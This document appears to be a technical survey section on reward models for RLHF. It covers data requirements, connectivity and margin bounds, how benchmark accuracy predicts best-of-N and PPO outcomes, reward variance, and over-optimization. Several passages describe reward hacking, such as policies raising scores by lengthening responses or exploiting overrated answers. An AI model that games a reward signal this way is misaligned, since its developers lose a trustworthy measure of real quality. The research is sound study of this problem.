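| Separate scores for 100 responses | 99 | 1.05 logits | 5,000 |
| All the weights in a layer on Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | Too few to estimate | 150,000 |

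Giving each of 100 responses its own score is a special case with 99 unknowns, because only the differences between scores matter. For this case, the formula gives nearly the same standard error as the earlier calculation for random pairs. Adding 900 responses would raise the number of unknowns to 999, whereas a model with ten feature weights would still have only ten.

Networks need much less data than a count of their weights suggests. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs, fewer than the 8,192 weights in their model's last layer alone, which sat on top of 70 billion other parameters. Pretraining had presumably already given the model representations of qualities such as correctness and tone, so the comparisons mainly had to determine how much each one mattered. Learning a subtle quality that the pretrained model represented poorly would take more data.

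Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a guarantee for rewards that are linear in known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the score gaps of the training pairs is at most

C × (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the assumed limits on the rewards allow. The bound has the same d/n as the simple formula, but its other factors are far more pessimistic. If gaps can reach 5 logits, γ is about 0.0066 and 1/γ² is about 23,000. The corresponding factor in the simple formula, 1/w, is less than 6. The result is useful for showing that the error grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of comparisons, but it shouldn't determine the size of a data set.

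Guarantees are much weaker without the assumption of linearity. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Sun and colleagues' bound shrinks as n^(−a/(a + d)), where n is the amount of data, a measures how smooth and regular the true preferences are, and d is the number of dimensions in the text's representation. With a = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With d = 3,072, it takes 2^1,537 times as much. The theorem covers any smooth reward, including ones that depend on thousands of dimensions in complicated ways. Human preferences are evidently much simpler.

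### Margin and connectivity

The linear guarantee covers pairs whose responses differ in ways similar to those in the training pairs. If the two responses in every training pair have the same length, the effect of length cancels out of every comparison, and no amount of such data can show whether people prefer shorter responses. A model trained on these pairs could fail when it compares a short response with a long one.

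Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity. They consider every pair of reward functions, f and g, that the network could represent, and calculate

(average squared disagreement about gaps in the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt)

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio. If the training pairs are random draws from the test responses, the ratio is always 2. In the length example, connectivity is 0 because two functions can agree on every training pair and still disagree about long and short responses. For per-response scores, connectivity describes how well connected the comparison graph is. A chain of neighbors is poorly connected, which is why it did so badly earlier.

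They prove that, up to constants, the average squared error in the gaps is at most

complexity / connectivity

The complexity term is larger for networks that can represent more functions, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the bound then takes either four times as many comparisons or a set of training pairs with twice the connectivity.

The other quantity is the margin, the true gap between two responses. If the error in a gap is smaller than the gap itself, the model still puts the responses in the right order. This leads to a guarantee for accuracy. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least

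(share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

where D is a constant. Accuracy here means agreement with the true order, so it has no ceiling from noisy answers. A small k counts more pairs in the first term but makes the second term larger, and the best guarantee comes from a value in between. Suppose D × complexity / connectivity is 0.02 and the gaps are distributed as in the running case. The best threshold is about 0.4 logits, which gives 0.78 − 0.125, or about 65%. Doubling connectivity raises the guarantee to about 72%.

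One set of simulations kept the order of the responses but spread their scores more evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Networks trained on these scores were more accurate, though the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. Another set varied the rejected responses from very poor to very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure.

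Their test on real data held the number of comparisons fixed. They trained four linear layers on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with 10,000 pairs from a different data set. They then tested all four on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
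| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Sets of ten thousand comparisons can thus differ greatly in usefulness. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to those datasets' emphasis on safety, which differs from the general instructions in the test. SHP had the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, and UltraFeedback did best, with a good combination of connectivity and margins.

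That explanation is plausible, but four data sets are too few to establish it. UltraFeedback had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. HH-RLHF had larger margins and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, but didn't produce more accurate models. The margins were also gaps between the trained models' scores, because the true margins are unknown. A Skywork reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The best-supported conclusion is that training pairs should resemble the choices the model will later make.

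### Measured gains from more data

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over 3 points across the whole range. Each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. At 1.1 points per doubling of the data, it would take more than seven doublings to match the 8-point difference between the best and worst data sets in the four-way test, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

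More recent results depend heavily on label quality. Liu and colleagues ran their data experiments on an early version of their collection with 16 million pairs. When they added 12 million pairs without checking them, the result did not improve on their starting model. When they filtered the pairs using human labels and language models guided by those labels, performance kept rising as they added data. It rose further when they put back rejected pairs with the labels reversed, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

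After training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the filtered mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher average benchmark score than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Selecting those pairs took far more work than their number suggests, so this doesn't mean that any 290,000 comparisons would be enough.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much help annotators need. They started from a model with an average score of 71.0 and added data that people had checked under different conditions.

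| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also machine-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone had changed scores by up to 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be chance, but the last is too large for that. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples improved the score by only 0.1 points. Careful checking appears to be a better use of a fixed budget than more unchecked pairs, at least when so much public data is already available.

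More data may also help with some preferences but not others. Liu and colleagues cite WorldPM, a 2025 study of preference models, as finding that performance improved with scale for objective preferences but not for subjective ones. One possible reason is that people disagree more about matters of taste, so a model reaches its maximum accuracy sooner.

The web-text experiments by Fan and colleagues show how much a reward model can learn before anyone compares responses. Performance rose steadily up to their limit of 11 million tokens. The average gain was 1.0 point with batches of 8 passages, 6.7 with 16 and 7.7 with 32, so most of the benefit of larger batches came from the first doubling. Larger batches provide more pairs from the same text because each true continuation is compared with more false ones.

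The difficulty of the pairs mattered even more. The gain was 0.8 points when Fan and colleagues cut the text only between sentences, and 7.7 points when they allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence. They explain that the second method kept more neighboring passages in the same batch, so the false continuations were often on the same subject and harder to reject.

Web text can't replace preference data yet. The best model trained on web text, with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.0 on RewardBench v2, while a Skywork model of similar size scored 78.2. Training on web text could be a useful first stage if comparisons are scarce, since the text costs almost nothing.

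### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer with a fixed budget can collect one pair for each of many prompts or several responses for each of fewer prompts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied a version of this choice in which each response has a numerical reward instead of a win or a loss. When the network chooses among a finite list of possible reward functions and learns from reward differences within prompts, their error bound has the form

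A / (number of prompts) + B / (total number of responses)

The first term reflects how much prompts differ, so collecting more responses to the same prompts doesn't reduce it. The second term comes mostly from noise in the rewards, which averages out over all the responses. The table uses A = 1 and B = 4 as an illustration.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Bound (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
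| 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 14 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 104 |
| 800 | 2 | 1,600 | 38 |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 18 |
| 800 | 512 | 409,600 | 13 |

With 10,000 responses to label, the best choice is two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. If only 800 prompts are available, a few more responses to each help a lot, but going beyond about ten adds little.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the main error term depends only on the total number of responses, provided there are enough prompts. The number of prompts needed depends on how unevenly the features vary among them. For example, if accuracy matters only in factual questions and tone only in personal ones, the data set needs many questions of both kinds.

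They also compared learning from differences between rewards with learning from the rewards themselves. Taking differences cancels anything that raises or lowers all the rewards for a prompt, which helps if the network can't represent those shifts. Learning from differences is less efficient if the responses to a prompt rarely differ in ways that matter, because learning from the rewards themselves also uses differences between prompts.

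To test this on language model data, they generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They trained linear scorers on 800 prompts, using between 2 and 512 responses per prompt, and used the scorers to choose responses to the other 200. With 64 or more responses per prompt, learning from differences led to better choices than the direct method for all three sets of rewards. With 512, the gap between the reward of the chosen response and the best available reward was 10% to 24% smaller than with the direct method.

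The experiment kept the number of prompts at 800, so it doesn't test how to divide a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues also leave Bradley-Terry training to future work. A win or loss is a noisier label than a numerical reward, which should increase the second term in the bound and make additional responses somewhat more useful.

For human comparisons, two fresh responses to each new prompt are still the best default. Ranking four or more responses makes sense when suitable prompts are hard to find, as in a specialized field, or when reading the prompt takes most of the annotator's time.

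## What held-out accuracy says about a reward model in use

Held-out accuracy on random pairs measures how well a reward model orders typical responses, but developers rarely use reward models for that. In best-of-N selection, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, so an error matters only if it changes which response comes first. In reinforcement learning, training changes the responses of the language model (the policy), so the reward model soon has to score text unlike its test set.

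### Equal accuracy, different choices

Suppose a language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, with the same spread of true scores as in the running case. The responses form 120 pairs. Each of the four reward models below matches the true order on 105 of those pairs, an accuracy of 87.5%.

| Error in the reward model's order | Response selected | Typical true score (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| The six worst responses are reversed | Best | 1.8 |
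| The best response is last | Second best | 1.3 |
| The six best responses are reversed | Sixth best | 0.4 |
| The worst response is first | Worst | −1.8 |

A random choice would average 0. If the errors were instead normally distributed and equally large for all responses, a reward model with the same accuracy would pick a response about 1.6 logits above average.

Testing the reward model against human answers would not expose the problem. Reversing the order of the six best responses lowers accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points from its ceiling, and so does reversing the six worst. Misplacing either the best response or the worst lowers it by about 8.5 points.

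Random pairs provide little evidence about the top of the range because few of them include the top response. It appears in 15 of the 120 pairs here, and in 2% of the pairs among 100 responses. A reward model that ranks the worst of 100 responses first and orders the rest perfectly is 98% accurate but always selects the worst response.

### Where benchmark accuracy predicts results

In practice, errors are rarely so badly placed, and benchmark accuracy does predict results in some settings. The best evidence is for best-of-N selection. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts for *RewardBench 2*. For most of them, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers then had 113 reward models each select from 16 responses by the same 8-billion-parameter language model, on seven other benchmarks covering mathematics,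 coding, factual questions and following instructions. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its selections.

Picking one response out of four is closer to best-of-N selection than judging a single pair is, which may have raised the correlation. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The benchmark is therefore good at separating strong reward models from weak ones, but less reliable for choosing between two strong ones.

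Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, looked for measures that predict the results of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena between responses from 20 language models. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program can check whether each response is correct.

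The analyst can use the second part to plot a best-of-K curve. For each K from 1 to 32, the analyst samples K responses at random and records how often the one with the highest score is correct. The curve should rise with K. If it rises and then falls, some wrong responses have very high scores, and larger samples are more likely to include one. Many reward models' curves rose and then fell on a set of programming problems.

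To connect these measures to training, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to score 16 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired each reward model's top response with a randomly ranked one and used the pairs to train nine versions of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between these versions and three unmodified Llama models.

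Accuracy on the human preferences was the best predictor of the votes, and the benchmark's correlation with them reached 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. But one reward model preferred the correct program in only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the version of Llama trained with it still came third of the nine.

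Some of the other measures used the reward model to rank the 20 language models and compared that ranking with the human one. These measures had close to zero correlation with the votes. A reward model can correctly rank language models by their average quality and still be poor at choosing between two responses to one prompt.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best measure probably looks better than it is. The nine versions also differed little in quality. The best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes, and four scored slightly below the original Llama, within the margin of error.

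### A weaker link in reinforcement learning

DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, trains on a fixed set of responses. Policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly sample new responses from the policy, score them and make the above-average ones more likely. The policy therefore has many more chances to find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 of their reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO on the same kind of preference data raised the average to 60.3, and PPO reached about the same level with suitable reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Weaker reward models gave worse results, so the benchmark was useful for identifying them, but a higher benchmark score within that range brought little benefit.

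A reward model's compatibility with the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, even if its score was among the highest. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

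Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce different policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, a reward model that scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer. POLAR is first trained to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model, then trained on human rankings. Versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks for policies trained using PPO with each version.

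| Policy | Before PPO | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

The larger version did better every time, but by 3.6 points with Llama and only about 0.6 with two of the other policies. A second experiment, in which Dou and colleagues skipped the first stage of training, gives more consistent evidence. The reward models remained competitive at predicting preferences, but the InternLM3 policy's average after PPO fell by 3.2 points with the smaller version and 2.4 with the larger one. Because POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt, these gaps may differ in size for ordinary reward models.

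A preference test can miss a reward model's bias toward long responses. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after training. A stricter score that also measured the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark. Some correct verdicts apparently rested on bad reasoning, which would make the models less reliable on new responses.

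Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between accuracy and performance in use, but the studies that test them are often small. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are generally good but only one meets a particular user's needs. No reward model exceeded 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. The researchers then used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and to train that model with PPO. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for the other benchmarks.

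The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. If six reward models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Testing each model on about a thousand pairs per subject measures its accuracy precisely, but doesn't make up for having only six models. The downstream tests also reused the benchmark's questions and criteria, which should have favored it over rival benchmarks.

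### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In policy gradient training, the policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses to a prompt. Suppose three equally likely responses have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The first is 0.4 above the average, so training pushes its probability up strongly. If the scores are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the order is the same, and so is the accuracy, but the push is 40 times weaker.

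Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to one prompt. They prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes their variance, so comparisons between reward models make sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

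Their main experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five new reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself and taking the rest from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows four of these six reward models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
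|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

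The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. It comes from only a handful of models and depends partly on the compressed reward model, which the researchers built to make their point. It also describes early training. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising earlier under the imperfect reward models and could even fall. High variance also has risks. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

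The compressed scores would not harm best-of-N selection, where only the order matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training.

Errors also differ in how much they affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) gives an example in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the true rewards first makes the mediocre response dominant. The policy then rarely writes the best response and can stall for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 gets the policy to the best response sooner. Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response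 that the policy almost never writes, make little difference.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. They don't penalize a wrongly ordered pair if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average, because training is then unlikely to favor that response. They tested the adjusted measure by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Another reward model supplied the true rewards, so these figures don't directly measure human preferences.

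### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when selection or training keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped improving and, often, started to fall. The more responses there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the reward model has greatly overrated the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how much additional training data helps. It used reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons for best-of-N selection from up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the largest gain in a simulated true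 reward. It fitted these peaks with the curve a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, raising M from 600 to 4,800 adds 0.38b to the peak, while raising it from 38,400 to 300,000, also about eightfold, adds 0.30b. More comparisons therefore allow more optimization before quality falls, but with diminishing returns.

### Tests to add to random-pair accuracy

To test the reward model on the current policy's responses, the developer samples two responses from the policy to each of several hundred prompts and has people compare them. Accuracy on other responses can be misleading, as it was in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. The developer has to repeat the test during training because the policy's responses change.

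To test **best-of-N selection**, people compare the response the reward model selects with a random one from the same N. With 16 responses and the spread of the running case, perfect selection would win about 84% of these comparisons, and selection no better than chance would win 50%. Repeating the test with larger N shows whether the model starts to select responses it overrates. If a program can check the answers, a best-of-K curve gives the same information without human judges.

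To measure accuracy among the top responses, people compare pairs drawn from, say, the four highest-scoring responses of 16. The highest possible accuracy is lower than for random pairs because these responses are close in quality. Even perfect scores would predict only about 63% of people's choices among the true top four. This test can't find excellent responses that the reward model has underrated, so people should also judge some lower-scoring ones.

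Measuring the variance of scores within a prompt needs no human judgments. The developer samples ten or more responses to each prompt from the policy, calculates the variance of their scores and averages it over prompts. If reward models are compared on a common scale, very low variance suggests that training will be slow. High variance is useful only if the reward model is also accurate on the policy's own responses.

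For best-of-N selection, the second and third tests matter most. For reinforcement learning, the first and fourth are essential, and a short trial run with each of the leading reward models is worthwhile if people then compare the resulting policies.
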